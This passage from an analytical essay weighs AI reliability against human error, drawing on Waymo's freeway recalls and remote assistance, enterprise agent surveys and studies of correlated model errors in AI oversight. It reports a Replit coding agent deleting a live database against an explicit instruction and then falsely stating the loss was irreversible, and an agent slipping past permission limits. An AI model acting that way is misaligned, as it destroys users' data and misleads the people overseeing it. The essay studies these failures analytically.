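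The fix did not solve the problem. Waymo's next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, calling its freeway driving an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The freeway ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.

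Waymo then stopped freeway trips in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Service on city streets was unaffected. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Rivers reported at the end of November that Waymo was still working on the remedy.

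Nobody was hurt in the eleven incidents, so they add nothing to the injury rate. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, its fleet would have driven about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November. That is one closed-lane incident in roughly two million miles, or more than six nines per mile. But a car can enter a closed lane only when it meets one. If Waymo's cars met a few thousand freeway closures in those weeks, they entered the closed lane at perhaps one in several hundred, which is between two and three nines. Waymo has not published the number of closures, so the true rate could be better or worse, and the average over all miles does not show it.

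The DMV said it was concerned that the incidents kept happening after Waymo had taken corrective action, in places where people were working on the road. Its public statements did not compare the cars with human drivers, who also stray into work zones and on average might do no better. The incidents came in groups, with five cars on one day in April and seven on one day in May, because every car runs the same software.

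The same thing happened with school buses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus would drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). NHTSA is now examining whether the new software works, and most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In May 2026 Waymo issued another recall because cars on faster roads slowed down for a flooded lane but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

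These failures fit Karpathy's description of a product meeting "different pockets of behavior that need patching" better than they fit his rule that each nine takes a constant amount of work. At least one cause of the May incidents was a bad trade-off between two hazards. Correcting such a trade-off can easily make the car worse at the hazard it used to avoid, so work on the later nines can include fixing problems that earlier fixes caused.

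Self-driving cars also show that high-stakes work needs more than a single error-rate requirement. Under the break-even formula, Waymo's crash record alone would have been enough to justify deploying its cars. The DMV effectively set a separate requirement for construction zones and withdrew the cars from freeways, while leaving them on city streets. The lesson for companies deploying AI elsewhere is to measure reliability for each kind of situation, especially the dangerous ones, and to be able to switch the system off for one kind without switching it off for all.

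### The people who help from a distance

Waymo's driverless cars still rely on some human help. When the software can't determine how to proceed, it can request advice from a remote assistance agent, who views the scene through the car's cameras. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for the 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo. They do not watch the cars continuously or steer them, and the software can reject their advice. Some staff in the United States can also prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, but Waymo told Congress that this had happened only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

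Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week in total, or less than two minutes per ride. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, human drivers would need about 200,000 hours to cover the same distance. The remote agents' work therefore amounts to at most 6 percent of the labour that human drivers would need. This figure excludes the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars, but Waymo has still automated an impressive share of the driving itself.

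Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, how often their cars request remote help, and his office reports that all seven refused to answer. Staffing figures set only a loose upper limit on the rate. If each request took 30 seconds and every agent was always busy, the cars could be making a request every three miles. The real rate must be lower, since agents need slack and some handle accidents, but the staffing figures alone don't show that requests are rare. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's remote staff had intervened every 2.5 to five miles, and Cruise's chief executive replied that the cars received assistance for 2 to 4 percent of their driving time.

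The companies differ in what their staff may do. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo is the only one of the seven that uses overseas agents. They are in the Philippines, make up half of its agents, and need only a local driving licence. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American agent, and about 250 milliseconds for an overseas agent. Some companies design their cars to pull over or stop if they lose contact with the agents for too long.

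Remote help can also introduce errors. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car had requested help because its software was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

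Karpathy told Patel that companies had moved the driver out of sight rather than removed the driver, though he said he was guessing about Waymo. The published record supports a weaker claim, that Waymo's driving is mostly automated and that its cars escalate a small share of decisions, the doubtful ones, to a person. It does not show that a driverless service would work without these people. A claim that driving has reached six nines therefore describes the reliability of the car and its support staff together.

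### Whether other AI systems get a head start

If other work follows the same path, a dependable product may come a decade after a convincing demonstration. Patel doubted that it would, because today's models start with perception and common sense. They should need no special training to understand, for example, a person waving cars in another direction. Moving AI into a new kind of work would then be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years.

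Waymo's expansion supports the second half of that comparison. It had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, both recent additions, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco. The Atlanta figure is based on only about seven crashes, but there is no sign that Waymo had to build up its reliability again in each city. It was operating in 15 cities by November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

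The handling of rare events did not carry over so well. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that expansion kept bringing the cars into situations they were not prepared for. Even Patel's example has turned out to be awkward, since one of the two recalls of November 2026 concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's signal, and then something briefly blocked the officer from view. The car had interpreted the gesture correctly, but deciding what to do next was harder once the officer was out of sight.

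Besides citing gaps in today's models, Karpathy pointed out that driving is a single task, while software engineering covers a much wider range. That range makes it harder to automate everything a programmer does, but it is less of an obstacle for a firm that wants to automate one narrow job, such as matching invoices to orders. Such a firm has a shortage of examples instead. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles every week, so it meets an event that occurs once in a million miles several times a week. A firm that handles 50,000 invoices a year would wait 20 years, on average, for a problem that occurs once in a million invoices.

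Patel also said that human drivers make a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be very hard to release. The two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. If an agent writes code 100 times as fast as a person, it does seven years of work in less than a month. At the same error rate per line of code, it would make serious mistakes 100 times as often, and people would have correspondingly less time to find them. Matching the human error rate per unit of work may therefore not be enough to keep the number of accidents from rising.

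Since Karpathy and Patel spoke in October 2025, general models have become much better at office work, as the benchmark results show, without ten years of preparation in each field. That favours Patel on how quickly AI can reach the first nine. The driving record mostly concerns the later nines, where Waymo's difficulties with closed lanes and school buses make Karpathy's caution look reasonable.

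### Where the precedent is close and where it is weak

The greatest difference between driving and most office work is how much time people have to catch mistakes. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 95 feet per second, so it would go almost 500 feet while a remote human agent took five seconds to answer a question. The car therefore has to be reliable with almost no human help, and a collision cannot be undone. When an AI agent drafts a contract, a lawyer can read it the next morning, and the firm can throw away a bad draft and ask for another.

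A car's computer also has to decide in a fraction of a second, which limits the size of the models it can run. Patel guessed that these models might have only tens of millions of parameters. Models for office work are thousands of times larger, run in data centres, and can spend minutes on a problem or produce several answers and compare them. Comparing answers adds nines of reliability when the attempts fail in different ways, but a car doesn't have time to do this.

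Cost also slowed the spread of self-driving cars. Each new robotaxi is another vehicle to buy and maintain, and Karpathy thought in 2025 that Waymo's service was still uneconomical. Another copy of a software agent costs very little by comparison, so a company that has a reliable one can deploy it widely within weeks. The time Waymo took to grow from its first driverless rides to its present size is therefore a poor guide to how fast software would spread once it was equally reliable.

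A company also needs a permit to run driverless cars in California, and the DMV can restrict that permit within days of an incident. Regulators' caution and public hostility may explain part of the industry's slow progress. In San Francisco, protesters disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and Karpathy asked what the equivalent would be for other AI systems. Most office software needs no permit, so firms can introduce it earlier, at a lower level of reliability. Medicine, law and aviation have their own licensing systems, so automation in those fields will probably proceed more as it has in driving.

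In other respects driving was the easier case. A car in difficulty can usually slow down and stop safely. Stopping is less safe on a freeway, which may be one reason driverless service came to freeways late. A crash also produces a report, a sensor recording and often a lawsuit, so Waymo learns about nearly all of its serious errors immediately. An AI that wrongly refuses a loan or overlooks a tumour may cause harm that nobody connects with it for years, if ever. Its developer would have fewer known errors to correct and no trustworthy error rate to publish. Few occupations have anything like the police records from which Waymo could tell how good its cars had to be.

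The precedent is therefore closest for work that happens in real time and cannot be undone, such as giving anaesthesia, directing air traffic or running a power grid. Humans already do these jobs very reliably, and a regulator has to approve any automation. A system that performs well in a demonstration could easily be ten years from working alone, and it will probably start doing so under restricted conditions with people on call, as Waymo did.

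The precedent is weakest for work that people or programs can inspect before it takes effect, such as writing code that has to pass thorough tests or preparing insurance claims for an adjuster to approve. A system with two nines can be useful there, so the long wait for driverless cars is weak evidence of when such a system will arrive.

Many jobs fall between the two, and a firm can move a job from one side to the other by changing how it organises the work. An agent that can delete records in a live database is much like a car at speed. If the company keeps backups and holds every deletion for a day, the agent's mistakes become reversible and it needs fewer nines. Prescribing medicine also allows time for a pharmacist to check each order, but a wrong dose that passes the check may go unnoticed. A hospital could therefore know less about its AI's true error rate than Waymo knew about its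 cars' after their first few million miles.

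## What enterprise pilots and deployed agents show

Companies in banking, insurance, software and many other fields already use AI agents for office work. If the argument is right, the agents in use should mostly be ones whose errors people can catch or undo, and errors should be a common reason for not using others. The first prediction mostly holds. The second is harder to check because companies rarely publish error rates, and most surveys are small, self-selected or paid for by a company with something to sell.

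### How teams deploy agents they do not fully trust

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2026), a study first released in December 2025 by researchers mostly at the University of California, Berkeley. They interviewed 20 teams, of which 14 had an agent in full production and six had one in a pilot with real users. They also surveyed people who build agents online and received 306 valid responses. The main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or pilots. Every survey question was optional, so some results are based on far fewer answers.

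Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 percent said ten or fewer, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Errors have less chance to accumulate in short runs, and a person who checks after ten steps has little to undo if something has gone wrong. Teams also limited the number of steps to save time, not only to contain errors.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the order of the work in advance. One insurance-claims agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each step but cannot change the plan. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox (a sealed-off copy of the real system) with strict automatic tests.

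Teams also restricted what their agents could access or change. Six gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses outages in computer systems and proposes a fix, which engineers then carry out. Three teams used sandboxes, and another built a layer of simplified commands between the agent and the live system. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could sometimes bypass these limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. About half of the surveyed agents serve the company's employees, who can spot mistakes before a customer sees them.

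People do most of the checking. Of 31 respondents, 74 percent said people check their agent's output, 52 percent used another language model as a judge, and 42 percent used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the output. Teams usually have time for these checks because two thirds of the surveyed agents are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond. Several teams said an agent that took minutes was still ten times faster than a person.

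Only 39 percent of respondents had compared their agent with the people or software that would otherwise do the work, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark for their agent. Programmers can test an agent's code within minutes, but the insurance team learns of some errors only when the company loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Without a human baseline, a company cannot apply the break-even formula, and it may keep a reviewer because it doesn't know whether it still needs one.

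Pan and colleagues conclude that reliability is the main obstacle to developing agents, but their survey supports this only weakly. Of 29 respondents, 11 (38 percent) ranked "core technical performance" as their top challenge, more than chose any other category. With so few respondents, the true share among similar teams could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 56 percent. Besides reliability, the category includes speed, computing resources and the ability to serve more users.

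The interviews are more informative. In five cases, agents made more errors as tasks became more complex, and in five, old computer systems or security rules limited what the agent could do. In seven, the team had too few tests and had to rely on experts to review the output. So slightly more teams were unable to measure reliability than saw errors increase with complexity. An agent might already be good enough for a job even if its owner can't show it, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about aircraft software.

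The study covers only agents that reached users, so it leaves out teams that gave up. It is good evidence of how companies use agents that are not reliable enough to work alone, but it cannot show how many projects failed because of errors. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from events for people who build agents. The interviewed teams used 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, so similar teams may now let their agents run for longer.

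Better models do not automatically make an existing product more reliable. Some teams kept old models running because they had built their instructions and tests around the quirks of one model, and a newer one broke the workflow. This is one reason a deployed product's reliability can lag behind reliability on a benchmark.

### Klarna, Replit and two cautious companies

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that a customer service assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent.

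In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Chum (2026), in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników*, describes the unexpected lesson as a need for experts on complicated cases. The Polish title translates as "Klarna dismissed 700 employees", but the 700 in Klarna's announcement was an estimate of the assistant's workload. Klarna kept the assistant, so its return to human service was only partial.

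Klarna's figures do not include an error rate. Repeat inquiries are a rough substitute, but they miss customers who get a wrong answer and give up. The average can also improve while the hard cases get worse. Most mistakes in customer service do little harm, so a company can automate much of it with only one or two nines of reliability. Klarna's experience is consistent with that, and with the argument's claim that the remaining, harder cases need more reliability.

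In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database that included records on more than 1,200 executives. Rabanser and colleagues cite the deletion as an example of a severe error. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no further changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that it could not be reversed, but Lemkin restored the data.

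Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate the development database from the live one and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing code. These measures restrict what the agent can do but don't make the model more reliable. An instruction in a prompt only makes a forbidden action less likely, while an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it. The incident does not show how often Replit's agent caused this kind of damage, because nobody outside the company knows how many times it worked on a live database without harm.

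Other companies have kept people in charge of the decision from the start. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of Duke Energy, an American utility whose agents coordinate the engineering simulations used to plan the electrical grid. Engineers review the results and make the decisions. DBS Bank in Singapore uses chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents to help prepare credit memos, which assess whether a borrower is likely to repay. Bank staff are responsible for the final analysis.

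A chain of 75 agents needs each agent to be very reliable. If each did its part correctly 99 percent of the time, errors were independent and nothing corrected them, only 47 percent of memos would be free of mistakes. At 99.9 percent, the figure would be 93 percent. The real chain may well do better, since a later agent can correct an earlier one. Lorica cautions that most published results on such projects come from vendors or from the companies themselves. The Duke and DBS accounts come from Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services. Lorica's account does not include how often engineers and bank staff correct the agents' work, which would be the most useful number.

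### The claim that 95 percent of pilots fail

In August 2025 news organisations around the world reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and the claim contributed to a fall in technology shares. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, which began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and develops infrastructure for AI agents. Between January and June 2025 the researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The table gives the share of organisations that reached each stage.

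| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95 percent includes every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell, and most of those never ran a pilot. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, pointed out that a quarter of the organisations that piloted a custom tool succeeded. Among those that piloted a general-purpose chatbot, four in five succeeded. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) had already criticised the chart for giving no sample sizes. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations, as Wiblin thinks, about ten piloted a custom tool and two or three succeeded. With so few pilots, the true success rate could be below 10 percent or above 50 percent.

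In the report, a tool counted as successfully implemented if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, a definition that has little to do with errors. An agent that made frequent mistakes could succeed if people fixed them cheaply, and even an agent that made none would count as a failure if it saved too little money for anyone to notice.

Challapally and colleagues blamed a "learning gap", meaning that most tools do not remember feedback or adapt to how a company works. They called it a myth that poor model quality was the main problem. But when they asked people at the 52 organisations to rate the barriers to wider use, concerns about the quality of the model's output ranked second, behind unwillingness to adopt new tools. BigDATAwire, a news site, noted that they insist the problem is fit but also point to tools that fail to learn, and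 never settle which is at fault.

Complaints about the learning gap are partly about reliability. One corporate lawyer told the researchers that ChatGPT was excellent for first drafts but "repeats the same mistakes", and wanted a system that improved over time for high-stakes work. When a junior colleague learns from a correction, the next draft needs less checking. A tool that learned the same way would become more reliable on one firm's work without any improvement in the underlying model.

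In the same report, users also chose between giving a task to AI and giving it to a junior colleague. For quick tasks such as emails, 70 percent chose AI, while 90 percent chose a person for complex projects. The projects lasted several weeks or involved managing clients, so they differed from the emails in length and difficulty as well as in how serious a mistake would be. The answers do not show which of these differences mattered.

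Wiblin also criticised the report for a conflict of interest. All four authors were working on AI agent systems, and they recommended agents with memory as the solution, naming NANDA's own technology. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can’t Trust Most AI Studies*, compared the report with one from the Wharton business school two months later, in which 75 percent of enterprises already had positive returns from generative AI. The two results do not necessarily conflict, since a company can profit from chatbots while its custom tools stall. Neither report gives the tools' error rate, so the 95 percent figure is not evidence for or against the nines argument.

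### How many companies let agents act without approval

Surveys about trust are more relevant to the argument. Fortune (2025) reported that in a July 2025 Harvard Business Review survey of 603 business and technology leaders, only 6 percent fully trusted AI agents with core business processes. Another 43 percent trusted them with only limited or routine tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised or less important work. Amazon Web Services and Workato, an automation company, sponsored the survey.

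The technology news site VentureBeat has asked whether companies would let an agent change live software or systems based on automatic tests alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 2026, 56 percent of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents either allowed this for some changes or were preparing to within a year, down from 75 percent in July. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

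Companies are unlikely to have changed their minds that much in a month. The two surveys drew on separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. August had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. August's sample also included more people with the final say on AI purchases, although the share fell among them too, from 88 to 61 percent.

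VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports a share of two thirds, from what was apparently an earlier survey of 157 enterprises. July's 75 percent may therefore have been unusually high. The comparison is uncertain because the two thirds may include organisations that have no autonomous agents. Including them would lower the August figure from 56 percent to 47.

Even if the fall was real, most of these changes were not high-stakes. In August, 32 percent of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they already allowed unreviewed changes, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24 percent were still building the systems to allow them.

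Plumb also reports that 61 percent of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then fail a customer within the past year. This figure does not measure the failure rate, since a company whose agent handles 100,000 conversations a year with four nines of reliability would still expect ten failures. The result confirms that passing an internal test is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in use, which may be why 30 percent of respondents expected human review to be their fastest-growing investment in reliability. Automatic testing came third, at 21 percent.

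Interviews show similar caution. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) draws on 16 interviews at 12 companies and sorts their practices into six levels of maturity. Nobody reported using agents in production at the top two levels, and at four companies the experiments were more advanced than anything in production. The researchers call this a verification gap because the agents could do more than anyone could check or certify. Companies filled the gap with human review, but it became harder to keep up as the agents produced more. The study can identify the problem but not how common it is, because it covers so few companies, most of them large and interested in AI.

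### Other reasons why projects stall

*Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption*, an essay from December 2025, uses several of these surveys to conclude that reliability is what holds agents back. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because people who run AI projects also blame poor data, old software, unclear benefits and legal risk, and their answers depend a good deal on who is asking.

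Two vendors' surveys found different main challenges with AI agents. In Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026*, they were connecting agents to existing systems (46 percent), access to good data (42 percent) and getting staff to change how they work (39 percent). In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, they were reliability and hallucinations (43 percent), security and privacy (42 percent) and accuracy (40 percent). Anthropic sells AI models, and the main challenges in its survey lie outside the model, while ChapsVision, whose survey ranks accuracy near the top, sells search software meant to make AI answers more accurate. The difference could come from the customers each company reaches and the answer options it offers, without either company distorting its results.

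Government statistics are free of that conflict and have far larger samples. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 American businesses to a Census Bureau survey, which had a response rate of around 10 percent. About 18 percent of businesses used AI. Of those, 66 percent used it solely to help people with their tasks. Among businesses that did use AI to replace tasks, 71 percent replaced only a small number. According to the paper's abstract, only 2 percent of firms reported a fall in employment because of AI. Assistance is therefore much more common than automation, as the nines argument would predict, but the same pattern would appear if companies preferred to keep their staff or had not yet reorganised the work.

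The survey also asked businesses with no plans to use AI why they had none. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that 63 percent of those in North Carolina, where results closely follow the national ones, said AI did not apply to their business. About 22 percent cited a lack of knowledge, about the same share cited privacy or security, and 7 percent cited cost. Smith does not list unreliable output among the reasons, though an owner who thinks AI makes too many mistakes might well answer that it does not apply. The survey covers every kind of AI and many small businesses that have never considered an agent, so it is better evidence of why firms ignore AI than of why a bank's pilot stalls.

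Case studies show that groundwork can take longer than building the agent. Lorica reports that the football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years combining customer records and replacing disconnected systems before it launched an agent to help fans. A more accurate model would not have removed the need to combine those records. The research firm Wood Mackenzie found that 88 percent of its AI prototypes had never reached widespread use, so it built a shared platform for developing and running agents.

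Data problems cause some errors, though. An agent that finds two addresses for the same customer will sometimes pick the wrong one, and a manager would reasonably record that as the agent's error. Cleaning the records might improve reliability more than a better model would. This overlap helps explain how data can be the main obstacle in one survey and accuracy in another, even if both describe the same failed projects.

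Unclear value can also conceal a reliability problem. Pal and Bhattacharya cite a 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of agent projects by 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. If staff have to check everything an agent does, the savings may be too small to justify the project. The company would blame cost, although a more reliable agent would have needed less checking. Errors were plainly a factor in another case Pal and Bhattacharya mention, in which McDonald's ended a drive-through voice-ordering trial with IBM after mixed results and repeated mistakes with orders.

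Some legal obstacles would remain however reliable the agent became. If the law requires a doctor to sign a prescription, an agent with six nines of reliability still needs the signature. Pan and colleagues found that 17 percent of respondents (only five people) ranked compliance and user trust as their top challenge, and that category combines regulation and privacy with whether users want the product.

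None of these surveys shows what would have happened to a stalled project if its agent had made a tenth as many errors, and managers asked about it could only guess. A company could find out by replacing the model with a more reliable one, keeping the data, software and task the same, and recording whether it then stopped reviewing the output. Companies replace their models often enough that some probably have these records already. Publishing them would provide much better evidence of the value of another nine than surveying more executives about their trust in AI.

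## How AI errors differ from human errors

An AI can be riskier than the person it replaces even if it makes the same number of errors. The damage depends on how often errors happen and how serious each one is. It also depends on whether people can predict where errors will occur, whether a second check would miss the same ones, and how many cases a single flaw affects.

### How often people make mistakes

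People fail at trivial tasks between one time in 200 and one time in 100, according to research METR drew on for one of its alternative curves. For harder work, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compiled decades of studies and found that people usually make one to five errors per 100 actions when they write, calculate or program. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, teaches analysts to start from one error in 100 when plant staff have to diagnose a problem and one in 1,000 when they only carry out an action.

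| Work | Human error rate | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out an action in a nuclear plant | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| Trivial tasks | 0.5 to 1% | 2.0 to 2.3 |
| Diagnosing a problem in a nuclear plant | 1% | 2.0 |
| Writing a line of code | 1.9 to 3.7% | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Filling in a spreadsheet cell | 3.9% | 1.4 |

The nuclear figures are starting values, not measurements, and analysts adjust them to the situation. The figures for code mostly come from inspections inside companies, so they include mistakes that colleagues then had a chance to correct.

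Undetected human errors were common in office work long before AI. If a spreadsheet's final figure depends on 100 cells and each has a 3.9 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 98 percent. Panko reports that intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets in use found errors in 94 percent of them. That sample may be skewed toward spreadsheets whose owners already had doubts, but Panko also finds that people notice very few of their own errors.

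People can make errors at these rates and still achieve many nines in driving and flying because most mistakes do no harm. A commenter on *Humans are very reliable agents* recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to notice and correct it. According to the post, only a handful of some 40 million commercial flights a year end in fatal crashes.

Another commenter argued that everyday jobs have developed around the mistakes people tend to make. Cars, for example, have steering wheels even though joysticks allow more precise steering. According to a third commenter, drivers using joysticks in tests crashed more often because they could easily swerve by accident. Safeguards designed around human mistakes work less well for an AI that makes the same number of mistakes, but different ones. A form that rejects impossible dates will catch a typist's slip, but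 not a plausible date that an AI copied from the wrong customer's file.

### Whether people can tell where the errors will be

Human errors often come at foreseeable times. Kelly and Boring's method multiplies a starting error rate by factors for conditions such as time pressure, stress and poor written procedures. In one of their examples, operators have to restore a plant's water supply. Having only just enough time multiplies their error rate by ten, high stress by two and the high complexity of the situation by five. An action that normally goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts then goes wrong once in ten, a drop from three nines of reliability to one. A manager who can see such conditions coming can prepare for them.

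Knowing where errors are likely to occur makes review much more effective, even when the error rate is the same. Suppose a clerk and an AI each process 10,000 insurance claims and get 100 wrong. All the clerk's errors are in the 500 most complicated claims, while the AI's are spread evenly. A perfect reviewer who checks those 500 claims will catch all of the clerk's errors but only about five of the AI's. This review cuts the clerk's error rate from 1 percent to zero, but the AI's only to 0.95 percent.

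The best-known evidence that AI errors are hard to foresee comes from models that are now several generations old. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, with questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reordering a list of medicines. It also surveyed people on how hard they expected the questions to be.

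People could partly predict where the models would fail, because every model did worse on questions that people considered harder. But no model was reliable at any level of difficulty. Larger and more heavily trained models improved mainly on the harder questions and kept failing some easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60 percent of the easiest questions right. The newer models also declined to answer far less often and instead gave plausible wrong answers, which the people checking them frequently accepted.

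The newer models gave more correct answers overall, but the study's title describes them as "less reliable" because users had a harder time knowing when to trust them. There were exceptions, such as GPT-4's almost perfect answers to science questions of low to medium difficulty. The people in the study were mostly not experts, and unlike current models, none of those tested reasoned at length or used tools.

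Later evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk but not gone away. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, but these examples don't show how common such failures are. METR still saw occasional failures on very easy tasks in early 2026, and Rabanser and colleagues found that just rewording a request could make newer agents fail.

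Repeating a task can also produce unexpected failures. *Beyond accuracy*, an evaluation of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run, although such failures are easy to see. The evaluation cites another study in which 83 percent of single-run rankings put at least one pair of models in a different order from the majority result of three runs.

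None of this later work repeats Zhou and colleagues' central test of whether people can predict and recognise a model's mistakes. It is therefore plausible but not established that the best current models' errors are harder to foresee than human errors. Even rare failures on easy cases would matter for high-stakes work. If 90 percent of a firm's cases are easy and its AI gets one in 200 of those wrong, reviewing only the hard cases leaves an overall error rate of at least 0.45 percent, or about 2.3 nines of reliability, however good the reviewers are.

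### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A firm that cannot foresee an AI's errors might have a second AI check everything. How much this helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. If each check misses a share *m* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss a share

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

A correlation of 0 means the checks are independent, and a correlation of 1 means they always miss the same errors. If two independent checks each miss 10 percent of errors, 1 percent get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5 percent, so the second check adds only about a quarter of a nine.

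| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Nines added by the second check | Both miss, if each misses 1% | Nines added by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.01% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.7 | 0.11% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.26 | 0.5% | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 0.04 | 0.9% | 0.05 |

Correlation between two checks' misses reduces the benefit of a good second check more than that of a poor one. A second check that misses only 1 percent of errors would add two nines if it were independent of the first, but it adds only 0.3 nines at a correlation of 0.5.

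Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a second set of about 12,000 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

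Random choice is a low baseline for judging how often models agree. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so two people answering independently would also agree more often than chance. Errors in the answer key also inflate the agreement, because two models that both give the true answer to a wrongly marked question count as sharing a mistake. The 60 percent figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often they fail together, and it does not mean a correlation of 0.6.

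Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that also accounts for how often models fail together. In its simplest form, it compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If they match on 91 percent instead, they are halfway between that chance level and perfect agreement, and they score 0.5. For two equally accurate models, this score is the same as the correlation in the table. The full measure also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

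Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. If the trend has continued, a firm that uses one model to check another and replaces both with better ones will see the first model make fewer errors, but the second will catch a smaller share of them.

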